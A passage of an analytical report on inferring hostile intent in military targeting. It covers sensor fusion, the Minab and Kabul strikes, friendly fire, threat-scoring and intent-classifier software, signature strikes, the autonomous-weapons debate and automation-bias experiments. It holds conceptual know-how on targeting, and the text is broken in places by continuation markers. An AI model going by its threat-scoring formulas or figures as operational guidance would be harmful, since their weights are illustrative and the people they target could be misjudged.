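An enemy can also reduce how much combined sensors reveal about intent. Insurgents who learn that the gun fires at drivers who don't slow down can tell their bombers to slow down. Failing to slow down might then be more common among innocent drivers than among attackers, and an alarm would be weak evidence of innocence.

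### What a network can add

To get past the ceiling, an army has to observe something else that differs between attackers and other people. The best argument for a network is that a sensor far from the checkpoint may pick up other traces of the same intent. In an invented example, the truck set out from a house where insurgents have built bombs, which is 20 times as likely for an attacker as for anyone else, and the driver then phoned a number that featured in an earlier attack, which is 15 times as likely. If these facts are independent of each other and of his driving, the odds that he is an attacker become 900 to 99, a probability of about 90 per cent. No camera trained on the last 300 metres of road could raise the probability that high. Several vehicles moving together, or a truck that has driven past the barrier twice that week, might also be informative.

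Networked sensors can also provide evidence that someone is not an attacker. If a routine Thursday trip to market is ten times as common among innocent drivers as among attackers, a record of such trips cuts the odds of an attack to a tenth of what they were. For a farmer with bad brakes, that record could matter more than any improvement to the camera.

In the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, the Pentagon expects AI to quickly compare data about a target from several platforms to corroborate it, and to help close gaps in intelligence, according to NDTV. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. The comparison corroborates the data only if the platforms' reports have separate origins.

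Linking evidence to a particular object is also harder when the evidence is a message. Software can match two radar readings to within a few metres, but an intercepted call about "the white pickup" could refer to any white pickup. Even if the call is genuine and the attackers will certainly use one of the district's 40 white pickups, the chance that a particular one is theirs is 2.5 per cent until further evidence separates them. An analyst who links the call to the truck on the screen is making a large inference, which people may later mistake for a fact about that truck.

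Networks also make it easy to count the same report twice. A soldier at one post radios that a truck looks hostile, and headquarters puts a red symbol on a shared map. A second post, which can't see the truck, repeats the warning in its own report. Headquarters now appears to have two sources, and software that treats them as independent raises the probability that the truck is hostile from 8 to 45 per cent. If the first post then reads the second post's warning and repeats it as confirmation, the figure reaches 88 per cent, although nobody has looked at the truck again.

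Software can discard repeated reports if each report carries its provenance, a record of the original observation it rests on. Armies can't always keep this record, because an intelligence service may remove a report's origin to protect an informant. For position estimates, engineers can use covariance intersection, which combines estimates safely without knowing how much they overlap, but loses some of the accuracy that fusion was supposed to bring.

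Old records and deliberate deception also cause errors. Database entries don't show how uncertain they are, so one that was right seven years ago looks as reliable as one from this morning. An enemy can also spoof sensors by feeding them false signals. A decoy tank fitted with a heater and metal reflectors may fool both an infrared camera and a radar, and the network then passes the mistake to everyone connected to it. The soldier at the checkpoint may receive only "hostile, 0.9". Unless he is told where that estimate came from, he can't tell whether it is based on three independent sensors or one rumour. Software that estimates intent directly doesn't remove this problem.

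### A school in an old database

Reports on the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike of 28 February 2026 explain why the intelligence about the building never reached the planners. The American targeting record described the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. In 2019, an American analyst noted changes at the site in a software tool with no link to the official targeting database. People reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

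That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual input. The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated database, MARS, but is years behind schedule. The Los Angeles Times reported that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the American forces' Maven Smart System as an AI-powered data-fusion and decision-support program that helped identify top-priority targets in the campaign. Some staff at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, expected Maven to catch old or conflicting intelligence, according to Zee News. It did not catch this case, though there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying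 intelligence deficiencies". Everyone involved could reasonably have thought that someone else was responsible for checking the record.

Accounts differ on how much warning the reviewers had. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* found that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. But Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, cites a CNN report that the targeting software flagged records that needed checking and that commanders ignored the alerts in their hurry to begin. Both accounts may be right, since reviewers could know that a record was old without knowing that the building was now a school. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to check.

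Minab was a failure of stored data. A link between the two systems might have exposed the error, as might an automatic check against public maps, which some targeting experts now propose, but someone would still have had to act on the alert. Most of these details come from unnamed officials. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to nearly 200. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October 2026 that officials planned to withhold the inquiry's findings until after the elections.

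### Shooting at one's own side

Ray Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He authorised his men to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet.

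Ramos's three inputs were probably weaker evidence than three independent reports would have been. The snipers and the machine gunners may have been looking at the same movement, and the intercepts gave both teams a reason to expect an enemy. The intercepts may have been accurate about an enemy somewhere nearby. His men had detected movement, but either the people they saw were misidentified or the intercepts referred to a different place.

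Ramos argues that close combat on the ground needs human judgement, which more data and computing power won't supply. His own case supports this poorly, because he did exercise judgement, and it failed because he lacked a fact about who was where, the kind of fact a network can deliver. He partly concedes this when he writes that software that fused the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His example of a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, is stronger. Better images would soon stop helping to distinguish these possibilities, but a soldier would face the same limit unless he had other information about the child.

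Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which were facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. All six crew members ejected safely. Later press accounts pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, it fired three missiles after the F-15Es appeared on local radar and hit all three jets.

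If that account is right, the radar detected the aircraft correctly and somebody misidentified them. The American pilots' intentions hardly mattered, because a correct identification would have settled the question. Binnie (2026) reports in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* that Iranian pilots later claimed on state television to have caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American base. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but such an intrusion would explain why the Kuwaitis expected enemies, and even weak evidence can lead someone to fire when they already think an enemy is likely.

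A similar incident followed on 4 December 2026, when the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian forces had just launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. CENTCOM has preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The full investigation is still open, and it isn't clear whether anything hit the jet directly. "Incorrect targeting" suggests mistaken identity, but it might also describe a missile that was aimed at a drone and locked on to the wrong aircraft. The findings will be useful because two aircraft from the same country ought to be among the easiest for a network to tell apart from the enemy.

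Detection can also fail, and another sensor in the right place may then be what a force needs. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* cites the Army's finding that defenders intercepted most of the incoming weapons but never detected this one. A force that has just failed to detect a drone has good reason to make its defences more sensitive, which can put its own aircraft at greater risk. No published evidence shows that this happened before the F-15Es went down.

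### Eight hours over Kabul

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is the case that bears most directly on intent. American troops were evacuating people from the city's airport, where a bombing by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 of them and more than 100 civilians three days earlier. In the 36 hours before the strike, the troops at the airport and the team directing strikes received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, and some of the intelligence conflicted. One recurring report was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. These details come from CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), a transcript of the commander's press briefing.

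As many as six MQ-9 Reaper drones watched a compound that the team had linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m., and the team followed it for eight hours. They saw men hand over bags, unload jugs and later load the boot with what the team took to be explosives. At 4:53 p.m. a missile hit the car in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

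The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. He stopped that day at his employer's office, but the team apparently didn't know what the building was. The containers held water that he was taking home because his home supply was unreliable, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. One of the bags was a computer bag, which alarmed the team because the airport bomber had used one.

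Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people and found no violation of law. The official summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported Said's view that the intelligence could be read as pointing to the right vehicle or as benign. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he thought the failure probably lay in "the correlation of that intelligence to a specific house" and car. In sensor fusion terms, this was an association error, in which the Americans misidentified the car and never found the Corolla that the intelligence described.

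A white Corolla was weak evidence to begin with, because the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan. Its arrival at the suspect compound strengthened the evidence, but how much is disputed. McKenzie was sure the compound was linked to ISIS-K, while Just Security cites later New York Times reporting that the military still didn't know where the building in the plot was. After the car reached the compound, the team mostly collected more observations of the same man at work. Six drones gave a better view of his car than one could, but not six independent reasons to think him hostile. The team already believed they had the right car, so they also took each new stop as confirmation. If the first match was wrong, all the later evidence that depended on it was very weak.

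After the missile hit, the team continued to misread what it saw. It saw a fireball larger than the missile alone should have caused and took it as a sign that the car had held explosives. CENTCOM later concluded that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause of the fireball.

Detection also failed. Investigators reviewing the video found a child visible at the compound two minutes before the strike, though Said insisted that the child was "100% not obvious". Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts elsewhere had seen signs of children, but their warning didn't reach the operators in time. Better communication might have saved those children even if everyone had still believed Ahmadi was an attacker.

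The error about intent was different because the drones did record a man collecting a bag and loading containers, but the team inferred the wrong purpose. McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, but that the team had no time to build a "pattern of life", a record of someone's ordinary routine. Airwars notes that the New York Times later found Ahmadi's actions to be typical of his working day. Footage from earlier days could have shown the team that he often made such stops and carried such containers. A seventh drone that afternoon could not have shown this.

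## Software that estimates intent from behaviour

The team watching the man in Kabul had to infer his purpose from his stops, bags and containers. Engineers have been writing software to make such inferences for decades. Much of it is for air defence, where a ship's crew may have many aircraft on the screen and can't study each one for eight hours.

### Scoring a threat

Air defence crews call the task threat evaluation. The textbook *Distributed Data Fusion for Network-Centric Operations* divides a threat into intent, capability and opportunity. An aircraft has the capability to harm a ship if it carries a suitable missile, and the opportunity if the ship is within range. Radar and knowledge of aircraft types can largely establish both, but software has to estimate intent from cues such as heading, speed, route and the reply to an identification query.

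The US Navy made better software for estimating intent a priority after two disasters in the late 1980s. The crew of the USS Stark failed to recognise an attacker, and the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker and shot it down. In *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), Liebhaber and Feher summarise studies of how experienced crews judge aircraft. They identified 18 cues, though people typically used 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were where the aircraft came from, its identification response, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from an air lane and the radar signals it gave off.

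Crew members first guessed the kind of aircraft, such as an airliner, and then compared each cue with what they expected from that kind. A poor fit raised the threat rating. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots added 1.8. The researchers found no sign that anyone dropped the first guess when the data conflicted with it. In about 36 per cent of such cases, crew members came up with an explanation that let them keep the guess.

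The researchers turned these habits into an algorithm and compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced people. The correlation was 0.71, and the algorithm differed from the experts no more than they differed from each other. That is a good result for software meant to rate aircraft as a crew would, but because the researchers compared the algorithm only with people's opinions, it doesn't show that the crews or the algorithm judged the pilots' intentions correctly. Software modelled on crews may also copy their mistakes, including their tendency to stick to a first guess. The officers distrusted numerical threat ratings, which they thought implied a false precision, and preferred "high", "medium" and "low".

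Designers can also write the scoring rule themselves. Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, in *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, use this one for air combat:

threat = hostile intent + capability

hostile intent = evasive manoeuvres + 2 × fire-control radar + countermeasures + political climate + non-friendly aircraft

Each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, except fire-control radar, which guides weapons to a target and counts double. Hostile intent therefore runs from 0 to 6. Political climate scores 1 in wartime. Capability runs from 0 to 4 and depends on the range of the aircraft's weapons and how soon it could attack.

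Benavoli and colleagues were mainly interested in handling uncertainty, and they chose their model's weights for illustration. In the model, a correct identification response gives 95 to 100 per cent confidence that an aircraft is friendly, while a missing response gives only 10 to 30 per cent confidence that it is not. The software can leave the remaining confidence unassigned instead of dividing it between friend and enemy.

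A careful treatment of uncertainty can't repair a poor definition of intent. Under this rule, a friendly fighter in wartime that has its fire-control radar on and is dodging missiles and releasing decoys scores 5 out of 6 for hostile intent, because being friendly lowers the score by only one point. The score counts signs that an aircraft is fighting, whichever side it is on. When the researchers varied three of the inputs, fire-control radar had the largest effect, which they say is unsurprising because they had given it double weight. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group later tried the same algorithm on threats to ships. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* describes the approach as promising but reports that the software needed more development.

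Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, used a more common method, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram of causes and effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. An aircraft's intent might be a cause of its heading, speed and identification response, and the software uses Bayes' rule to infer the intent from them. The diagram can also include innocent causes. A pilot who flies around a storm may leave the air lane and depart from the flight plan, and a network that includes the storm won't count these as two separate signs of hostility. But a designer has to think of including the storm, and someone has to supply the probabilities. Few aircraft attack warships, so many of these probabilities are likely to be experts' guesses.

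### Which goal would make these actions sensible?

Another approach is to start from possible goals and work out which of them would make the observed actions sensible. Computer scientists call this goal recognition or plan recognition. Early programs matched actions against a library of known plans. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) recounts that Ramirez and Geffner replaced the library with planning software in 2009 and 2010. In their framework, a goal becomes more likely if the person's actions fit the best plan for reaching it, or one nearly as good.

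Bayesian inverse planning turns this into probabilities. It treats behaviour as the output of a more or less rational planner and works backwards to the goal:

probability of a goal given the actions ∝ prior probability of the goal × probability of the actions given the goal

For the last term, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a standard formula in which an action becomes exponentially less likely as the effort of reaching the goal that way rises. A parameter, β, sets how strongly people are assumed to favour the option that takes the least effort.

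Suppose the pickup comes to a fork well before the checkpoint. The right-hand road is 2 kilometres longer for a driver going to market but 4 kilometres shorter for one going to the checkpoint. With β at 1 per kilometre, the formula predicts that 12 per cent of market drivers and 98 per cent of attackers will turn right. If one driver in 100 is an attacker and the rest are going to market, a right turn raises the probability that the driver is an attacker from 1 to about 8 per cent. With β at 0.25, which allows for more detours, the same turn raises it to only 2 per cent. Unless somebody has studied how local drivers choose their roads, the designer has to guess β, and in this example the guess can change the estimate fourfold.

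The list of possible goals can matter even more. Inverse planning methods typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones, according to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025). Suppose 5 of the 99 harmless drivers are visiting houses beside the barrier, but the designer left those houses off the list. Once the truck has passed the last track back to the market, an attack is the only listed goal that still explains the route, so the software puts the probability of an attack close to 100 per cent, when the correct figure is one in six, or 17 per cent.

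The method can also estimate what a person believes, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* does. A driver who mistakes the soldiers for bandits may sensibly speed up, and software that considers only goals would miss this explanation. To include it, the designer needs some idea of how often drivers make that mistake, which may depend on whether the road has had recent robberies.

### Classifiers trained on labelled tracks

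Machine learning can take over much of this design work. Researchers give a program many tracks labelled, for example, "hostile" or "non-hostile", and it learns to predict the labels of new ones. Three papers from 2026 apply this approach to aircraft and drones: *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj), *AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues) and *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere).

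| Study | Data | Source of the intent labels | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutia and colleagues | 4,000 simulated flights of 20 seconds each, by eight kinds of aircraft and missile | Rules about the target's type and movement | 93% with three labels |
| Chen and colleagues | 990 simulated drone flights | The script that generated the flight | 72% with five labels |
| Bayizere | Simulated drone flights | The simulation's own categories | 95% with six labels, against 90% for a very simple method |

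In Bhutia and colleagues' data, a target is attacking if it is pointing at the pilot's own aircraft and closing in. An attacking fighter is labelled "hostile" and an attacking airliner "suspicious". The classifier receives the target's estimated type and the share of time it met each movement rule, which is nearly the same information used to assign the labels. Its score of 93 per cent therefore shows mainly that software can recover the researchers' own rules. The simulation has no pilots, so it contains no intentions to discover. The definitions are also odd in places, since an attacking military helicopter meets the conditions for both "hostile" and "suspicious", and a fighter that is flying away can only be "suspicious", never "non-hostile".

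The paper does address the real difficulty that intent can change. A standard way of combining evidence over time scored only 85 per cent because it relied on early evidence for too long. The researchers' version starts again when new evidence conflicts strongly with the old. Its accuracy fell from 93 to 87 and then 81 per cent as they added more noise to the test data.

Chen and colleagues set a harder test using 22 flight scripts, each written for one of five intents: transit, reconnaissance, probe, strike or escape. They tested their models on scripts left out of the training, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising a path. Their best system gives one camera picture and a written summary of the radar track to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. It recognised 94 per cent of strikes but only 24 per cent of probes, in which a drone tests a boundary without committing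 to an attack. The difference between a probe and a strike would matter a great deal to a commander deciding whether to fire. The system's average score across the five intents rose from 44 per cent with the first quarter of the radar track to 70 per cent with all of it.

Without training on these flights, the same language model got 20 per cent right, which is no better than chance, even though its input included each drone's payload. The payload did not affect the correct answer, because the researchers flew every script with every payload and classified each flight by its script. An unarmed drone on a strike script therefore counted as a strike. The model had only about 2 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

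Bayizere's simulated intents were easy to tell apart, since a method that used only eight simple statistics got 90 per cent of them right. The full classifier had a larger advantage when the data were noisy. Bayizere also describes a fault, since corrected, in how the system combined its detectors. Each detector gave a confidence score for its own answer, but the fusion software treated this score as confidence that a drone was present. When the detectors received only background noise, all three correctly reported no drone, but the system produced a threat score of 0.68, enough for its second-highest alert level.

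### What the scores measure

All three accuracy figures measure agreement with a simulation. Bhutia and colleagues point out that research on military intent has no shared public benchmark, and earlier studies each used their own simulated data and definitions of intent. So scores of 93 per cent in one paper and 72 per cent in another don't show which system is better.

Reliable labels of intent for training the software are hard to get. If soldiers shoot the driver of a pickup, they may never learn what he intended. If they search every truck that stops, they find out which ones carried bombs, but software trained on the results learns only about drivers who stop. Investigators can sometimes establish intent later from a confession or a captured order. Judgements made straight after an attack are less reliable. After the Kabul strike, for example, the team wrongly took the fireball as a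 sign of explosives.

Test sets also tend to contain a far higher proportion of attackers than real roads or skies do. One in five of Chen and colleagues' test flights was a strike. Suppose a system recognises 94 per cent of strikes and wrongly labels 5 per cent of other flights as strikes. On that test set, 82 per cent of its strike alarms would be right, but over a city where one flight in 100 is a strike, only 16 per cent of them would be. The software may also be used in conditions its training data didn't cover, such as a province where the supposedly suspicious road is the only one open after rain.

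Opponents can change their behaviour on purpose. Classical goal recognition assumes that people pursue their goals more or less efficiently, and it usually deals with a single encounter. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) criticises it for neglecting opponents who meet the same observer repeatedly. Deceptive path planning seeks routes that mislead an observer about the traveller's destination, and this paper's experiments use an observer that learns. Learning gives the observer only limited help, because the opponent can influence what it learns. For example, insurgents could send harmless trucks down a suspicious road for a month and then send a bomb down an ordinary one.

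*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a case of deception in which an enemy has tampered with a tank's data feed so that it shows civilians in front of a building. By coincidence, civilians really are walking there. The soldier in the tank has a true belief and a good reason for it, since the feed has been reliable before, but would have believed the same if the street had been empty. On the philosopher Robert Nozick's account, the soldier doesn't know that civilians are there, because knowledge requires a belief that would change if the facts did. Software that scores intent from a track fails the same test whenever two aims produce the same track, because the score would stay the same if the aim changed.

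### Signature strikes

Human analysts also infer intent from behaviour. In pattern-of-life analysis, they study a person's routine for activity that seems to indicate fighting. The team over Kabul had no time to do this. In a signature strike, the attackers don't know who the people are and target them because their behaviour matches a "signature" of militant activity. The United States carried out such strikes with drones in Pakistan and later in Yemen.

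A signature can be strong or weak evidence. Men loading rockets into a launcher are probably taking part in hostilities, but in a district where most men own rifles, a group of armed men in a truck may be going to a wedding. The New York Times reported in 2012 that some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria too lax and joked that the agency saw a terrorist training camp wherever three men were doing jumping jacks. The newspaper also reported that the government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. If so, the government could hardly learn from its mistakes, because almost every unidentified man it killed would appear to confirm the signature.

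The Obama administration defended its drone strikes as lawful and precise. From 2013, its policy outside areas of active hostilities required near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. In 2016 the Director of National Intelligence denied that the government treated every military-age man near a target as a combatant. He estimated that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities killed between 64 and 116 civilians from 2009 to 2015. Independent counts were much higher. The official figures cover all of these strikes together, so they give no separate error rate for signature strikes.

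In January 2015, an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no reason to think hostages were there. The analysts seem to have been right about whose compound it was, but a drone can't record a pattern of life for captives who never go outside.

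### The dispute over machines and intent

Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that software can't make these judgements because reading intent takes human understanding. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, writes that "Humans understand one another in a way that machines cannot." Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, quotes this and similar arguments in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) and rejects most of them. The two sides disagree about how often intent matters, how well people read it, whether software could do as well, and whether accuracy should decide the question.

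Human Rights Watch has called the assessment of intentions "key to distinguishing targets". Heller replies that soldiers can usually go by uniforms and outward conduct, which is largely accurate as a description of the law. He accepts an exception from one of the organisation's own examples, in which a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look real and she shouts nothing to explain, Heller agrees that a person would be better than a machine at recognising play. Armies could show how common such cases are by publishing how many of their attacks relied on a target's status and how many on an interpretation of conduct. Attacks that rely on interpreting conduct probably make up a small share in a tank battle and a large share at a checkpoint in a civil war.

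The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that people are good at reading intentions because evolution gave them a powerful ability to interpret each other. Heller responds by citing experiments in which that ability failed. American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often just after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Students holding a gun were more likely to think they saw one in someone else's hand. Operators of Patriot air defence missiles made different decisions about the same aircraft depending on the order in which they received the information. Heller adds that bomber crews never see the people they kill, and that a drone's camera misses many of the cues people use to read each other.

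These experiments show that people make mistakes, but most of the experiments tested how well people recognise objects rather than intentions. A better experiment would use recordings of people whose aims investigators had already established, and have foreign soldiers, local residents and software estimate those aims. The soldiers and residents would see some of the events up close and others through a drone's camera. If the residents did much better than the soldiers, local knowledge would matter more than being human. If both groups lost their advantage over the software when they watched through the drone's camera, Heller would be right about remote warfare.

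Heller agrees with the critics that machines will never read minds as people do, but he expects them to do well enough by recognising behaviour. His evidence is again mostly about objects. One system sorted photographs of consumer products about as accurately as people did, and another recognised certain types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Chen and colleagues' results are more relevant, and their best system missed three quarters of the probes even in a simulation. None of these results shows what software will eventually manage. A convincing test would use real events where the intentions are known, in places new to the software, and let opponents adapt to it.

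Heller thinks machines should be compared with actual soldiers, who may be exhausted, terrified or grieving for a friend. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot can hold its fire while it gathers more information because it doesn't have to protect itself. This is an advantage at the checkpoint, where a gun without a crew could let the truck come closer, although the people behind the barrier would still be at risk. To decide by error rates, armies would need to know how often soldiers and software fire at harmless people, and how often they miss attackers, given the same cases and information. None of the studies above measures this. Heller's prediction that machines will comply with the law better than soldiers may come true, but no published error rate for judging intent supports it yet.

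Even a lower average error rate might not be enough, because a thousand guns with the same software may all misjudge the same kind of driver until somebody notices, whereas a thousand soldiers will misjudge different drivers. Some objections don't depend on error rates. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that weighing civilian lives against a military aim involves values that aren't fixed, which would leave testers without correct answers to check the software against. Heller replies that soldiers have no reliable way of weighing them either. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" even if it is more accurate than people. Heller answers that the people who choose what the machine will target have already made the decision, so the machine doesn't decide anything.

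## Human approval before each attack

Because software may mistake a driver with bad brakes for a bomber, armies often promise that a person will approve each attack, a design called human-in-the-loop. During the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. How much this protects an innocent driver depends on what the person approving the attack knows and how much time they have to check.

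At the checkpoint, the software nominates the pickup as a target by outlining it in red on a soldier's screen, with the label "hostile, 0.93". The soldier checks the label against anything else he knows, then approves or refuses the shot. The truck will reach the barrier in 18 seconds. If the software needs 4 seconds to track and classify the truck, the soldier needs 3 to notice the outline, and the gun must fire at least 5 seconds before the truck arrives, he has 6 seconds to check the label. Holding fire when he can't decide protects the driver but leaves the soldiers at the barrier exposed.

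When the weapon is far away, approval also requires a working radio link. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian developer's account of ten drones that lost their link in 2026 and used onboard software to find and attack Russian soldiers. An army that requires approval would have to program such drones not to attack whenever the enemy jams their link.

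### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer who sees only "hostile, 0.93" has no more evidence about the driver than the software has. He could refuse every proposed target that scores below 0.95, but an engineer could have built that rule into the software, and beyond that he can only guess.

If the screen also shows the thermal picture, the soldier may notice that the supposed rocket launcher is a farm sprayer. The picture helps much less in judging the driver's intent, so the soldier needs information from another source. A guard further down the road may have searched the truck two minutes ago and found only onions. The guard's torch is cruder than the thermal camera, but his report is valuable because the two are unlikely to be wrong about the same trucks.

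The soldier also needs time to call the guard, and he must be free to refuse. If his commander questions every refusal but no approvals, the soldier will learn to approve. The consequences of mistakes also encourage approval, because wrongly refusing to fire may get his friends killed within seconds, while nobody may ever discover that he wrongly approved an attack.

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, argue that human control is meaningful only if the person has enough time and information. They compare a badly designed weapon to a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver can't prevent the crash but gets the blame for it. They also point out a trade-off in when people exercise control. A person who decides at the last moment can use the latest information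 but has little time to think, while someone who decides in advance has time but knows less about the situation.

### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer with independent evidence catches 80 of the errors and approves the other 20. A reviewer who relies on the same information as the software catches 10 and approves 90. In both cases a human has approved every attack that goes ahead, which satisfies a rule that requires only human approval.

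Reviewers also mistakenly refuse some of the lawful targets they check. The table uses an assumed rate of 5 per cent for each of these two reviewers and includes two others for comparison.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Lawful targets refused | Share of approved attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has independent evidence | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Relies on the software's picture | 90 | 45 | 9.5% |
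| Refuses one nomination in ten at random | 90 | 90 | 10% |
| Has independent evidence but can check only 200 nominations, and approves the rest | 84 | 9 | 8.6% |

A reviewer who refuses attacks at random catches as many errors as one who relies on what the software shows, but the attacks that go ahead are exactly as likely to be wrong as if nobody had reviewed them. To show that its reviewers are careful, an army therefore has to know whether the attacks they refuse would have been mistakes, not just how often they refuse.

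The last reviewer is as skilled as the first but has too much work, and approves more than four times as many wrong targets. A second reviewer with independent evidence would help. If the second also caught 80 per cent of wrong targets, only 4 of the 20 that the first approved would get through. But a second reviewer who mostly trusts the first one's approval adds little, and each may check less carefully, expecting the other to catch mistakes.

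### Experiments on following machine advice

The figures of 80 and 10 per cent are invented. Psychologists have tried to measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, usually in studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between following wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it. At the checkpoint, the soldier could approve fire on an innocent driver or ignore a bomber whose truck has no red outline. Most of the experiments below measure only the first kind of error.

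Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task, deciding whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, participants classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing.

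People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds where they could. The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, and the results fit this. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. But switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and many participants had good reason to take advice. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

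*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment with people much closer to military operators. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The comparison group was 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. The advice was right in about half of these trials. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

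Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets more careful, though they did not test this directly. The cadets were already better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly against 52 per cent for the civilians, but adjusting for this did not remove the gap. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, whether it was human or AI. This is generally sensible, but it couldn't help them here because the advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others. A reviewer who relies on a system's test record needs that record to be accurate and to apply where the army is using the system.

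The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Taken literally, that would mean they rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The figure probably includes many trials in which people already had the right answer and kept it, so it is poor evidence that people distrust machines.

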